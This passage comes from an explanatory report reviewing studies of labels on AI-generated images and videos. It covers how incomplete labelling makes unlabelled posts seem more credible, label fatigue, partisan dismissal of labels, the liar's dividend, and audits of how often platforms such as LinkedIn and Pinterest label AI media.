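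average change in belief in AI images = −0.094c + 0.018(1 − c)

The drop in belief for labeled AI images and the rise for unlabeled ones cancel when about 16% of AI images are labeled. Below that share, labels make the average AI image more believable. At 30%, labels help slightly, lowering average belief by 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The gain of 0.018 is uncertain. The researchers' interval for a very similar estimate, adjusted for participants' characteristics, runs from 0.006 to 0.031, which would put the break-even coverage between about 6% and 25%. Pennycook and colleagues warned that tags would increase belief in false headlines overall if fact-checkers tagged fewer than a third of them. Their figures give a break-even point of about 26% for belief in the first experiment and 32% for sharing in the second.

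These percentages illustrate the problem and shouldn't be used as targets. One reason is that the 0.018 combines real photographs with AI images, while the formula needs the figure for AI images alone. Using 0.011 instead lowers the break-even coverage to about 10%, but that estimate isn't distinguishable from zero, and if the true value is zero, there is no break-even point.

The other difficulty is that the formula applies the gain for unlabelled images, measured when half of the AI images carried labels, to every other level of coverage. For a well-informed viewer, the gain would shrink as coverage fell. When half of all posts are AI-made, as in this experiment, labelling half of the AI posts lowers the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made from 50% to 33%. Labelling 30% of them lowers it only to 41%, which gives viewers about half as much reason to trust unlabelled posts. If the gain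 shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 0.0095 at 30% coverage and would approach zero as labels became rarer. Labels would then reduce average belief in AI images at every level of coverage.

Real viewers probably fall somewhere in between. They see a platform's labels but can't tell how many AI images it missed, so they may not realise how low coverage is. Pennycook and colleagues note that the effect may shrink if people believe that most headlines go unchecked. Researchers could test this by showing different groups the same images with, say, 10%, 30% or 70% of the AI ones labelled, and comparing how much credibility the unlabelled images gain.

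An average can also hide who benefits from incomplete labelling. The experiment labelled AI images at random, but on a platform the malicious ones are the most likely to go unlabelled. If a platform labelled 80% of its AI images but missed all of one network's fake war footage, the formula would give an average change of −0.072, which looks like a success, but the change for the fake footage would be +0.018.

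Late labels create a similar gap. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 Facebook email indicating that the "disputed" tag appeared more than three days after fact-checkers had disputed a story. Until the label appears, even a fake that the platform will eventually catch circulates unlabelled and may gain credibility from the labels on other posts.

### Do labels also make people more suspicious?

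*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments on political news posts with 11,044 participants in total, more than 12 times as many as in the German study. When only some of the AI-made media carried labels, people rated unlabelled content as more authentic. The larger sample makes a fluke much less likely, and the finding agrees with the German one even though participants judged different posts. The labels also reduced belief in true claims, so a platform that labelled more AI images to limit the implied authenticity effect would reduce belief in a larger number of accurate posts.

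Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) reached a different result in *It Works When It Works*. They first ran two online experiments on political images. Labels made people think humans had been less involved in creating an image, whether or not AI had made it, but didn't change whether people thought the image was truthful or whether they would engage with it.

In a follow-up study, Sanderson and colleagues examined how people who had seen labelled AI images judged later AI images without a label. The total effect was close to zero, which they attribute to two influences that roughly cancelled out. Seeing labels led people to infer that an unlabelled image was more likely to be human-made, but it also made them more sceptical of images in general.

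The evidence for the total effect is stronger than the evidence for how it divides between two causes. Researchers can randomly assign who sees a label but not who becomes more sceptical as a result, so dividing the effect requires extra assumptions.

Still, the explanation fits the earlier formula, because a viewer can learn two things from a label. The platform labels AI images, which is a reason to trust the unlabelled ones, and the feed contains AI images, perhaps more than the viewer had thought. Suppose someone starts out believing that 10% of posts are AI-made. After seeing several labels, they decide that the true share is 18% and that the platform catches half of the AI-made posts. The chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made is then still about 10%. If they had instead decided that the share was 30%, with the platform still catching half, the chance would rise to almost 18%, and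 unlabelled posts would look more suspicious than before.

An older experiment on text supports the idea that people's beliefs about the mixture of human and AI content matter. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and described them as written either by AI or by a person. The AI description lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of both, which the researchers called the Replicant Effect. Someone who had never considered that their feed might be a mixture would learn this from the first AI label.

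This could explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Pawelczyk and colleagues told all their participants beforehand that they would be judging whether the events in the pictures had really occurred. The control group was therefore already wary, and labels could do less to make the other groups more suspicious. Even so, the results hint at some extra scepticism. The three labelled images lost about 0.28 points of belief in total (3 × 0.094), while the nine unlabelled ones gained only about 0.16 (9 × 0.018). If labels had merely moved suspicion from some images to others, the totals should have been about equal.

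The studies also differ in what they measured. Sanderson and colleagues asked about human involvement in making an image, and Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether the event happened, so a change in one set of answers need not come with a change in the other.

The most important difference may be the kind of image. Sanderson and colleagues found an effect near zero for unlabelled AI images. Pawelczyk and colleagues also found no significant gain for those, but a clear gain for real photographs. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other on unlabelled fakes, and an effect of around 0.01 would be compatible with both. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found a gain for unlabelled content in general, which could come from real images, AI images or both.

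### When more trust is a good thing

A large part of the implied authenticity effect may be a benefit, though critics often describe it as a cost of labelling. Participants in the German experiment gave real photographs of actual events a score of only 0.63 out of 1, and one of Donald Trump in a safety vest scored just 0.53. Doubting genuine pictures is also a mistake, and it adds to the liar's dividend. A gain of 0.024 for such photographs corrects a small part of that error.

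Because most posts in most feeds are presumably real, this benefit could be large in total. In a feed of 1,000 posts with 100 AI images, 30% of them labelled, the 900 real photographs would each gain 0.024 and the 70 unlabelled AI images would each gain 0.011. The total gain for the real photographs would be about 28 times that for the unlabelled fakes. This ratio is rough, since both estimates come from an experiment in which half the images were AI-made, and the smaller one may be zero. Comparing totals also gives every mistake equal weight, though believing one fake picture of an attack might do far more harm than doubting many genuine pictures of party conferences.

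Believing that a photograph is real is also different from believing the post that contains it. All the real photographs in the German experiment showed the events they appeared to show, so more trust in the picture meant a more accurate belief. On a platform, the same trust can make a post more believable when it puts a false caption on a genuine photograph, which fits Höltervennhoff and colleagues' finding on human-made images.

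## Attention studies: whether people notice labels and stop noticing them

Viewers may never see a label, may see it but forget it before judging the post, or may have seen so many labels that they no longer notice new ones, which is label fatigue. A bigger label should help people who overlook a small one but may do little for people who have learned to ignore labels of any size. Most studies can't separate the three cases because they rely on what people remember afterwards, and someone who never saw the label gives the same answer as someone who forgot it.

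### Overlooking a label

Some people miss a notice even when told to read it. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people news articles, many with a notice at the top about how AI had contributed. In interviews, six of the 40 said they hadn't noticed or read the notice in at least one session. Three of the six had one-line notices, and three had notices of several sentences. All 40 came from a research campus and read in a laboratory with an eye tracker, so the proportion who miss or skip notices is probably higher among people reading at home.

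On real platforms, the label may not be on the screen. YouTube puts most of its labels in the expanded description, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that Meta's labels often appear only when someone expands the post. In interviews for *Signals of Provenance* (2025), five sighted participants used single-line labels, but none of the blind or low-vision participants did. One participant described navigating a page without hearing any label announced.

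Eye tracking can show more than an interview, but researchers have rarely used it to study AI labels. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 review of 23 studies with 778 participants, compared how people look at AI-made and human-made material and found no pattern that held across text, pictures and video. Long looks were more often a sign of difficulty, uncertainty or checking than of liking.

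Prajod and colleagues tracked how people read articles with notices disclosing AI use. Readers spent about 19% longer looking at articles with a one-line notice than at articles with a detailed one, even though the detailed notice added more text. The researchers suggest that a short notice leaves readers with a question it doesn't answer. One of their short notices said only that AI had added "an extra layer to the editing process", which would leave most people wondering what the AI had done.

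The gap may also come from differences between the readers. Separate groups saw the two kinds of notice, and the eye-tracking results come from only 30 people, so a few slow readers in one group could produce a gap this large. Across all the articles, neither kind of notice differed significantly from no notice. The measurements covered the whole page, so they can't show how long anyone looked at the notice itself.

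The October 2026 experiment in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* tested labels on pictures. Thirty people (average age 26) each looked at 240 faces for four seconds per face while the researchers recorded their eye movements and electrical brain activity. Half the faces were AI-made and half were photographs. The bottom right corner of each picture had the label "Made with AI", the label "Made by a human" or no label, and the labels were sometimes false.

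Labels didn't change how quickly people first looked at the picture. On AI faces, a label led to about 4% more fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot), but each was about 5% shorter, so total viewing time hardly changed. On real faces, labels barely changed the number of fixations. The researchers think viewers may have gone back to check an AI face against its label, but they treat the difference between real and AI faces as provisional because the two sets of faces came from different databases.

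The brain recordings suggest that people registered the labels quickly. A response between 200 and 350 milliseconds after the face appeared, associated with detecting something unexpected, tended to be larger when a label was present. A slightly later response, associated with reconsidering what one is looking at, tended to be larger when the label contradicted the face's real origin. Both estimates are uncertain because their 95% intervals narrowly include zero. Participants also had to say after every face whether they thought AI had made it, so they had more reason to look for labels than people do while scrolling.

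### Forgetting where a picture came from

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, tested what people remember when nothing directs them to the label. They asked 2,870 British adults to read a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Some saw the original news-agency photograph, with or without the photographer's credit. Others saw a closely matched image made with OpenAI's DALL·E, with or without a caption calling it AI-generated. Participants then chose whether to ask for the site's weekly newsletter, and only afterwards answered whether the image was AI-generated.

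| Picture | Said it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Genuine photograph, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Nearly half (47.2%) of the people who saw the genuine photograph without a credit said it was AI-generated, which is relevant to doubts about genuine recordings. But they could answer only "yes" or "no", so people with no idea had to guess, and guessing alone would produce about 50%. The 47.2% therefore includes an unknown number of people who had no firm belief about the picture.

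The label raised the share of "yes" answers on the AI image by 5.8 points. If everyone who noticed and remembered the label answered "yes", and everyone else answered as the unlabelled group did, then only about 11% of participants used the label when they answered. With roughly 700 people in each group, the margin of error on that figure runs from about 1% to 20%. By contrast, almost everyone who saw the AI label on Gallegos and colleagues' policy messages believed it.

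Participants spent more than 90 seconds on the article page on average, which Adena and colleagues take as evidence that inattention doesn't explain the poor recall. But people spend most of their time on a page reading the article, and they can read every paragraph without looking at a caption. Eye tracking would have shown how many participants looked at the label and then forgot it.

Neither the AI image nor the label detectably changed demand for the newsletter. People's beliefs about the picture predicted demand much better. Those who thought it was AI-made were about ten percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was genuine. Among people who held the same belief, demand did not vary systematically with the picture they saw or whether it had a label.

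This doesn't prove that the belief put people off, because someone who already distrusted the site might both decline the newsletter and suspect its pictures, and people who had just declined might have suspected the pictures afterwards to justify their choice. Adena and colleagues tried to address this by using only the increase in belief caused by the randomly assigned label. By that estimate, believing the image was AI-made lowered ratings of the site's quality, but the estimated effect on newsletter demand was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

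The method assumes that the label affects the ratings only by changing what people think about the picture. But at least one participant concluded from the caption that the whole article was AI-written, and Altay and Gilardi found that readers of headlines made the same inference. If many participants did this, the label also lowered the ratings by changing what they thought about the text, and the estimate of the picture's effect is too large.

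### How attention to a repeated warning fades

Label fatigue builds up over many exposures, unlike forgetting, which can happen after one. Psychologists attribute this fatigue to habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. Biologists have found habituation in every organism they have studied, including single-celled ones.

Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, explain why people pay less attention to repeated computer warnings. The brain forms a model of a warning the first time it appears, then automatically and unconsciously compares later warnings with that model. If they match, the person pays less attention. Each repetition strengthens the model, so attention keeps falling. If a day passes without the warning, the model fades a little and some attention returns. If the warning's appearance changes, it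 no longer matches the model and people pay attention to it again.

In an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues describe, people saw the same pop-up message many times in quick succession. When its text then changed, only 14% noticed immediately.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a study by the same team that tracked habituation over a working week. Fifteen people lay in a brain scanner for half an hour on each of the five days. Every day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest rotated through four variations: an added symbol, a red background, a jiggling movement and a zoom.

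Brain activity in areas that process images dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. The average number of eye fixations on a warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. Attention fell more slowly for warnings that changed their appearance.

### Three weeks of app warnings

People who look less at a warning may still obey it, because they may recognise it at a glance. To measure behaviour, Vance and colleagues built an Android app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The instructions told students to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and a quiz checked that they knew which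 four. The analysis covered 102 students, who saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day.

Students who always saw the same warning design rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. Students whose warnings kept changing among 16 designs, with different looks and animations, also started at 87% but ended at 76%. Varying the appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

The paper's statistical model implies that the odds of obeying a warning (the chance of rejecting a risky app divided by the chance of installing it) halved about every 26 warnings with the fixed design and every 58 with the varied one. Varying the design slowed the decline without stopping it, but three weeks is too short to show whether the two groups would eventually obey warnings at the same rate.

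Habituation may not be the only reason for the decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the warnings were false alarms, which researchers call the "crying wolf" effect. Three weeks of daily homework may also have made them careless. Vance and colleagues point out that neither group came to harm, yet the group with varied warnings stayed much more careful. This is a good argument that habituation contributed, though the changing designs might also have kept a dull task interesting.

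The study also left out 32 of the 134 students who signed up, because they stopped taking part in the first week. If these students were the most easily bored, the true decline could be steeper.

### Do AI labels wear out in the same way?

No published experiment seems to have shown people AI labels over days or weeks and measured whether their response weakened. Wang and colleagues say that repeated labelling might affect people differently from labelling a single article, as they did, and Prajod and colleagues call for studies of repeated exposure. The closest is the experiment on faces, in which each person saw 160 labels in one session. Comparing responses to the first and last labels could show whether the response weakened, but only over minutes of exposure to isolated faces.

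The evidence that people stop noticing AI labels therefore comes from studies of other warnings. Habituation probably applies to AI labels too, since it isn't specific to computer security and people tend to get used to small notices that look the same on every post. People could also see labels much more often than the students saw warnings. Someone who scrolled past 200 posts a day, 15 of them labeled (invented figures), would see as many labels in five days as the students saw warnings in three weeks.

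Some of the fatigue may come from other kinds of warnings and notices. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) notes that people who get used to ignoring warnings in one setting may do the same in a similar one. Six participants in Prajod and colleagues' study thought readers would skip a long AI notice, comparing it to cookie banners and terms of use.

AI labels shouldn't produce the same 32-point drop, because the app warning interrupted the students and required them to choose, while an AI label sits beside a post and requires no response. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) cites a study in which 79% of people turned back at a warning that blocked their way, but only 13% did so when the warning appeared alongside the content. If few people act on a label the first time they see it, its effect has less room to shrink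 with repetition.

The students also had a right answer, which was to reject the app every time, whereas a viewer who scrolls past the label on an AI picture of a sunset has done nothing wrong. The viewer may have taken in the label at a glance, as drivers do with a familiar road sign. Researchers who measured only eye fixations would count that as fatigue. They would also need to test whether viewers still use the label on the rare post where it matters, such as fake war footage.

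That rarity causes a problem that a new colour or animation can't solve. If most labelled posts are harmless, it is reasonable for people to give labels less attention, and they would continue to do so even if every label looked new. Varying the design of AI labels could also make them harder to recognise, since people learn what a symbol means by seeing it in the same form. The students didn't need to recognise a familiar design because they had to read the list of permissions each time anyway.

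*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes a browser plug-in that changes how a participant's social media feed looks, without the platform's involvement, and records clicks, likes, shares and comments. To test whether people notice labels and later stop noticing them, researchers could randomly assign participants to see no labels, identical labels or labels that change, and compare the first week with the sixth. The plug-in works only for people willing to install it, and only in a web browser, so it would miss what they see in a phone app.

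## Comparisons between viewers: do people dismiss labels they dislike?

People who notice a label can still refuse to believe it. Suppose a woman sees "AI-generated" on a flattering picture of her candidate and decides the label is wrong. She may think the platform's software makes many mistakes, in which case she would also doubt the label on a flattering picture of the other candidate. Or she may doubt it because she likes what the picture shows, and would have accepted the same label on the opponent's picture. This second reaction is motivated dismissal, which means rejecting a label because its message is unwelcome.

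A platform can reduce ordinary distrust of its labels by making fewer mistakes or showing its evidence, but this would do little to persuade a viewer who doesn't want the label to be true.

### Why comparing parties isn't enough

If a label on a picture flattering to Democrats has less effect on Democrats than on Republicans, that doesn't prove wishful thinking, because the two groups may start with different beliefs. Suppose software labels 70% of AI pictures and wrongly labels 5% of real ones, and two viewers both know this. They see a picture of a senator visiting a flooded town. Before seeing the label, one viewer gives it a 20% chance of being fake. The other has read that the senator often visits disaster areas and gives it 5%. After seeing the label, the first viewer should think it 78% likely to be fake and the second 42%, even though they trust the label equally.

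A better experiment would show the same people the same label, from the same source, on posts that suit their politics and on posts that don't. Beforehand, researchers would ask them how likely each claim seemed and how often they expected the label to be wrong. People who distrust the source in general would discount the label on both kinds of post. People who dismiss labels they dislike would doubt the label more on posts that suit their politics, even after accounting for their earlier answers.

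Those earlier answers may also reflect wishful thinking, so some researchers assign people a motive at random. Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes a study in which Hubeny and colleagues randomly put more than 600 Americans in Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, instead of relying on their real party loyalties. The teams should be equally knowledgeable on average, so if people judge claims in their own team's favour, the likely reason is motivation rather than knowledge.

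*Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) applied part of the better design to fact-checks. It compared fact-checkers who did and didn't share participants' politics, and falsehoods that did and didn't suit participants. It concluded that partisan fact-checkers can correct false beliefs. No published experiment on AI labels seems to have used the full design.

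### Do corrections backfire?

The strongest form of dismissal would be a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief it is meant to weaken. This differs from the continued influence effect, in which a correction weakens the false belief but does not eliminate it.

The idea became popular after the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published *When Corrections Fail* in 2010. Students read a mock news story about President George W. Bush and Iraq, and some versions added that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely than other conservatives to believe that Iraq had possessed such weapons. One explanation is that people convince themselves by silently arguing against unwelcome news. However, when Nyhan and Reifler ran a modified version of the experiment, the effect didn't reappear among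 conservatives as a whole.

Larger studies have mostly failed to find a backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants and found none that reliably backfired. Researchers who split a small sample by ideology and test several claims will sometimes see a correction appear to backfire by chance, and that result is more striking than finding that a correction worked modestly.

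### Labels from fact-checkers whom people distrust

Labels rarely backfire, but they might still do nothing for people who distrust whoever applies them. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, tested this in 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. They first checked their eight-question measure of trust in fact-checkers on another 1,000 people. People who placed themselves further to the right trusted fact-checkers less. Among Republicans, those with more news knowledge and stronger analytic skills were more distrustful, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the distrust.

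In the experiments, participants judged true and false headlines, and a randomly chosen group saw warning labels on most of the false ones. Ten experiments measured belief and 11 measured willingness to share.

| Reduction caused by labels | All participants | Those who most distrusted fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Sharing of false headlines | 24.7% | 16.7% |

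Among the people who most distrust fact-checkers, warning labels kept a little under half of their average effect on belief and about two-thirds of their average effect on sharing. *Online misinformation warning labels work despite distrust of fact-checkers* (2024), a short summary of the research, concludes that labels are not useless for this group and do not backfire.

The percentages may exaggerate the gap, because they are relative to each group's belief in the headlines without labels. In an invented example, 30% of all participants and 40% of distrusters believe a typical false headline when it has no label. Labels would then lower belief by 8.3 percentage points overall and 5.2 points among distrusters, which is a smaller gap than the one between 27.6% and 12.9%.

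The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) lists five possible reasons why people who distrust fact-checkers still respond to their labels. They may accept that one headline is false while doubting fact-checkers in general. They may think fact-checkers are skilled but choose their targets unfairly. Some Republicans may say they distrust fact-checkers mainly to show loyalty to their party. A label might also prompt people to look harder at the headline and find its faults themselves. Finally, people may worry about looking foolish if they share a post marked as false. Only this last explanation predicts the finding that distrust weakened the effect on sharing less than the effect on belief.

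Martel and Rand couldn't assign distrust at random, so something else about distrustful people, such as their news habits, might explain why labels affected them less. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, avoided this problem, but tested a chatbot instead of a label. They had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT over three rounds. The chatbot was 28% less persuasive when researchers had first portrayed it as politically biased. Distrust therefore reduces the effect of a correction, but most of the effect remained even though participants had just heard a reason to disregard the source.

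Distrust may weaken an AI label more than a fact-check, because software often applies the label and nobody publishes the reasons for it. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence on who should issue warnings as mixed. But one study it cites, by Yaqub and colleagues, found that labels from fact-checkers deterred sharing more than labels from news media, the public or AI.

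### AI labels and political groups

Researchers who have compared political groups' responses to AI labels have found little difference, but their samples were too small to rule one out. Pawelczyk and colleagues had 289 participants on the left, 561 in the centre and only 27 on the right, or about nine right-leaning people for each of the experiment's three versions. If each person gave one rating, a comparison of nine people with nine others would have a margin of error of roughly 0.9 SD, more than three times the label's average effect of 0.27 SD. Each person rated several images, which narrows the margin, but not nearly enough.

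One of 24 subgroup analyses showed a difference that looked significant, among people with no degree or an unusual one, but it disappeared after correction for the number of comparisons. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 (24 × 0.05 = 1.2).

Gallegos and colleagues tested labels on AI-written policy messages and found the same pattern across parties. Their sample was 49% Democrat and 20% Republican, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, which leaves about 107 Republicans for each version of the label. The label had almost no effect on anyone's views, so there was little effect for Republicans to resist.

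Wittenberg and colleagues had a much larger sample, and found that labels' effects differed somewhat with characteristics such as age and digital literacy, but the differences were small and inconsistent between their two experiments. They would have struggled to detect moderate dismissal even in their October experiment, where the "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.105. Splitting the sample into two equal political groups would double the margin for the difference between them, to 0.21. They could probably have detected the difference if the label had lowered belief by 0.28 SD in one group and not at all in the other. If the reductions had been 0.19 and 0.09, the gap would have been well within the margin of error.

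The campaign-ad experiment by Scott Brennen's team comes closer to a test of motive. Labels hurt candidates from the viewer's own party, the ones they should have hurt least if people dismissed unwelcome labels. This shows that people will hold an unwelcome label against their own side. It doesn't show that they are even-handed, because they may already have rated opposing candidates too low for a label to lower those ratings much further.

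Viewers' attitudes to AI might also affect how they respond to labels, but in Lin and Zhang's Chinese study these attitudes mattered for false posts on only one of the two topics. That isn't clear evidence that either enthusiasts or sceptics dismiss labels.

### Citing the video instead of the warning

Most of the warned viewers who judged the deepfakes to be fake cited something in the video, not the warning, as their reason. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that these viewers may not have trusted the warning, which appeared to come from the social media platform.

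This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people explaining themselves often leave out what the questioner obviously knows, and the questioner had just shown them the warning. More importantly, the ratings show that the warning changed people's minds. Viewers in the second experiment also rated whether the video was a deepfake, on the same −3 to +3 scale they used for guilt. Those who saw the fake without a warning averaged 0.27, and those who saw it with the specific warning averaged 1.88.

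Between 18% and 40% of viewers, depending on the experiment, rejected or doubted the specific warning. This looks like ordinary doubt, because John Carter and Amelia Palmer are fictional and nobody had a political stake in them.

### Rejecting what is real

People who want to avoid an unwelcome truth can also decide that a genuine recording is fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan's information environment, calls such a recording a "perceived AI deepfake".

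In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, 1,800 people judged political images from a set of 40, half of them AI-made and half real photographs. Participants correctly identified 82% of the AI images but called 36% of the real photographs AI-generated. They often made this mistake with photographs that conflicted with their party's views. Motivated dismissal would produce this pattern, but a photograph that contradicts someone's beliefs about a politician will also seem less likely to be real to a person who has no preference about whether it is real.

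Politicians can exploit this doubt to dismiss real evidence as fake, a benefit that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) cites an American mayor, Jim Fouts, who called recordings of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes" although experts had confirmed they were authentic. The doubt can do harm even when no politician is hiding wrongdoing. In Gabon, a video showed the president looking healthy, and a claim that it was a deepfake helped prompt an unsuccessful coup.

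Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw a false claim, invented by the researchers, that the story was fake, while others saw no response. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

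| How people learned of the scandal | Effect of stressing uncertainty on support | Effect of blaming opponents on support |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four experiments combined | +0.17 SD | +0.21 SD |
| Video, February 2021 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Video, November 2022 | No significant effect | +0.14 SD |

Lying worked against written reports but failed against video, except just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling was probably high. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in November 2022.

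Partisan motives may have added to the dividend, but much of it came from people with no reason to protect the politician. When a politician blamed opponents over a written report, support rose most among people of the politician's own party, by 0.28 SD, but it also rose by 0.17 SD among supporters of the other party.

Claiming the story was fake helped politicians more than apologizing did, by 0.10 standard deviations. A simple denial helped nearly as much as the fake-news claim, and the difference could be due to chance. So the dividend may depend less on AI than its name suggests, since politicians have always been able to deny stories.

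Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that falsely dismissing evidence as fake can work against video too. In early 2024, they recruited 182 people, mostly students, through German-language channels and showed them real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech while allegedly drunk. Half then read a false claim that the video was a deepfake, and half read an apology. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, and were more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

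Much of that gap could be the damage politicians did to themselves by apologising for being drunk at work, because nobody in the experiment saw one stay silent. The researchers estimate that viewers' greater suspicion of the video accounts for only 0.20 of the 1.22 points. We can also learn little about motive from the experiment, since few Germans have any loyalty to a Texas or Connecticut legislator. More worryingly, viewers were unsure even after an apology. They rated the video of the Texan politician, Dade Phelan, 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant "undecided" about manipulation, although he had apparently just admitted it was real.

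A false label on a real video supports a liar who claims the video is fake. The false warning that lowered belief in the genuine Carter confession also raised the video's average fakeness rating from 0.33 to 0.97. Viewers were harder to mislead in Clark and Lewandowsky's vegan experiment. The false warning on the real video of Amelia Palmer raised the fakeness rating only from −0.60 to −0.39 and lowered the guilt rating from 2.00 to 1.56, and both changes could be due to chance. It helped that people checked the video instead of simply obeying the warning. Checking will help less as AI videos lose their visible flaws, because viewers will no longer be able to tell by looking carefully whether the warning is right.

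### How much dismissal costs

Dismissal seems to shrink a label's effect without removing it, though most of the evidence comes from studies of fact-checks and a chatbot. Suppose AI labels also lose half their effect on people who strongly distrust them, and that 30% of viewers distrust them this much. A label that lowers belief by 0.21 SD among everyone else would then lower it by about 0.18 SD on average, a loss of 15%. Labelling only 30% of AI posts would remove 70% of the effect, so on these assumptions missing labels are a much bigger problem than dismissed ones.

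However, an average across all viewers may be the wrong measure. According to the MIT brief, exposure to online misinformation is concentrated in fairly small groups, and in the United States conservatives, who distrust fact-checkers more, also share more misinformation. If the distrustful 30% accounted for 80% of the views of false posts, the average effect per view would be about 0.13 SD, and dismissal would reduce the label's effect by 40% instead of 15%.

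## Audits: how much AI media is labelled on real platforms

A realistic estimate for 2025 is that 30% of AI-generated posts carried a visible label. In an October 2025 audit, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them (33%). Other audits have found rates from under 2% to 67%. The results vary so much mainly because platforms look for different signals, and because some auditors counted only the labels that platforms added while others also counted those from creators.

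### How a platform learns that AI made a file

The most direct signal that an image is AI-generated is metadata. When someone generates an image, the AI tool writes a statement of its origin into the file. With Content Credentials, the tool also calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs both the statement and the fingerprint with a secret key. On upload, the platform's software recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature. If both are in order, it can show a label. An older method uses the Digital Source Type field from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry. The field is easy to read, but on its own it has no signature to prove who filled it in. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* reports that nine of the platforms it covers, including Facebook, Instagram,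 TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn, describe relying on such signals.

A simple watermark might consist of 40 tiny adjustments to an image, each up or down in a pattern that only the company knows. The detector counts how many of the 40 match. In an unmarked picture about 20 will match by luck, so the company has to set a higher threshold. If it requires 32 matches, about one unmarked picture in 11,000 is wrongly identified as marked. If it requires 36, that falls to about one in 11 million, but the detector also misses more marked pictures whose pattern has weakened through ordinary editing. Real systems are more elaborate but involve the same trade-off. People can also remove watermarks on purpose, just as they can strip metadata.

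The other two methods work without a mark in the file: the uploader can declare that it is AI-made, or the platform can run a classifier, which is software trained on real and AI-made media to estimate which kind a new file resembles. Pinterest uses classifiers alongside metadata, and in 2026 YouTube began automatically labelling some realistic AI content that uploaders had not declared, according to Satish M's *AI Labels Everywhere* (2026). Of the four methods, only a classifier could catch a fake when the tool adds no mark and the uploader doesn't declare it, but it is also the only one that relies on an estimate.

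### Test posts of known origin

Platforms tend to publish total label views, which don't show what share of AI posts are labelled. Meta reported that its "AI info" label loaded more than 380 billion times on Facebook and more than a trillion times on Instagram during 29 days of October 2024, but Meta didn't estimate how many AI posts went without a label. On Facebook, people clicked on the label or took some other action about once in 15,000 views.

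Auditors can measure labelling without knowing how much AI media a platform hosts by posting AI media themselves, since every one of those posts should have a label. Indicator did this over three weeks for its October 2025 audit of Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Pinterest had the highest rate, labelling 55% of the test posts. Google and Meta regularly failed to label media from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool. Platforms may have detected some of the AI media they left unlabelled. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped create the C2PA standard for recording a file's origin, told Indicator that many platforms read this data but sometimes use it only internally.

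In March 2026, Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. IPTC then worked out which marks each platform seemed to recognise.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Marks recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Google's and OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
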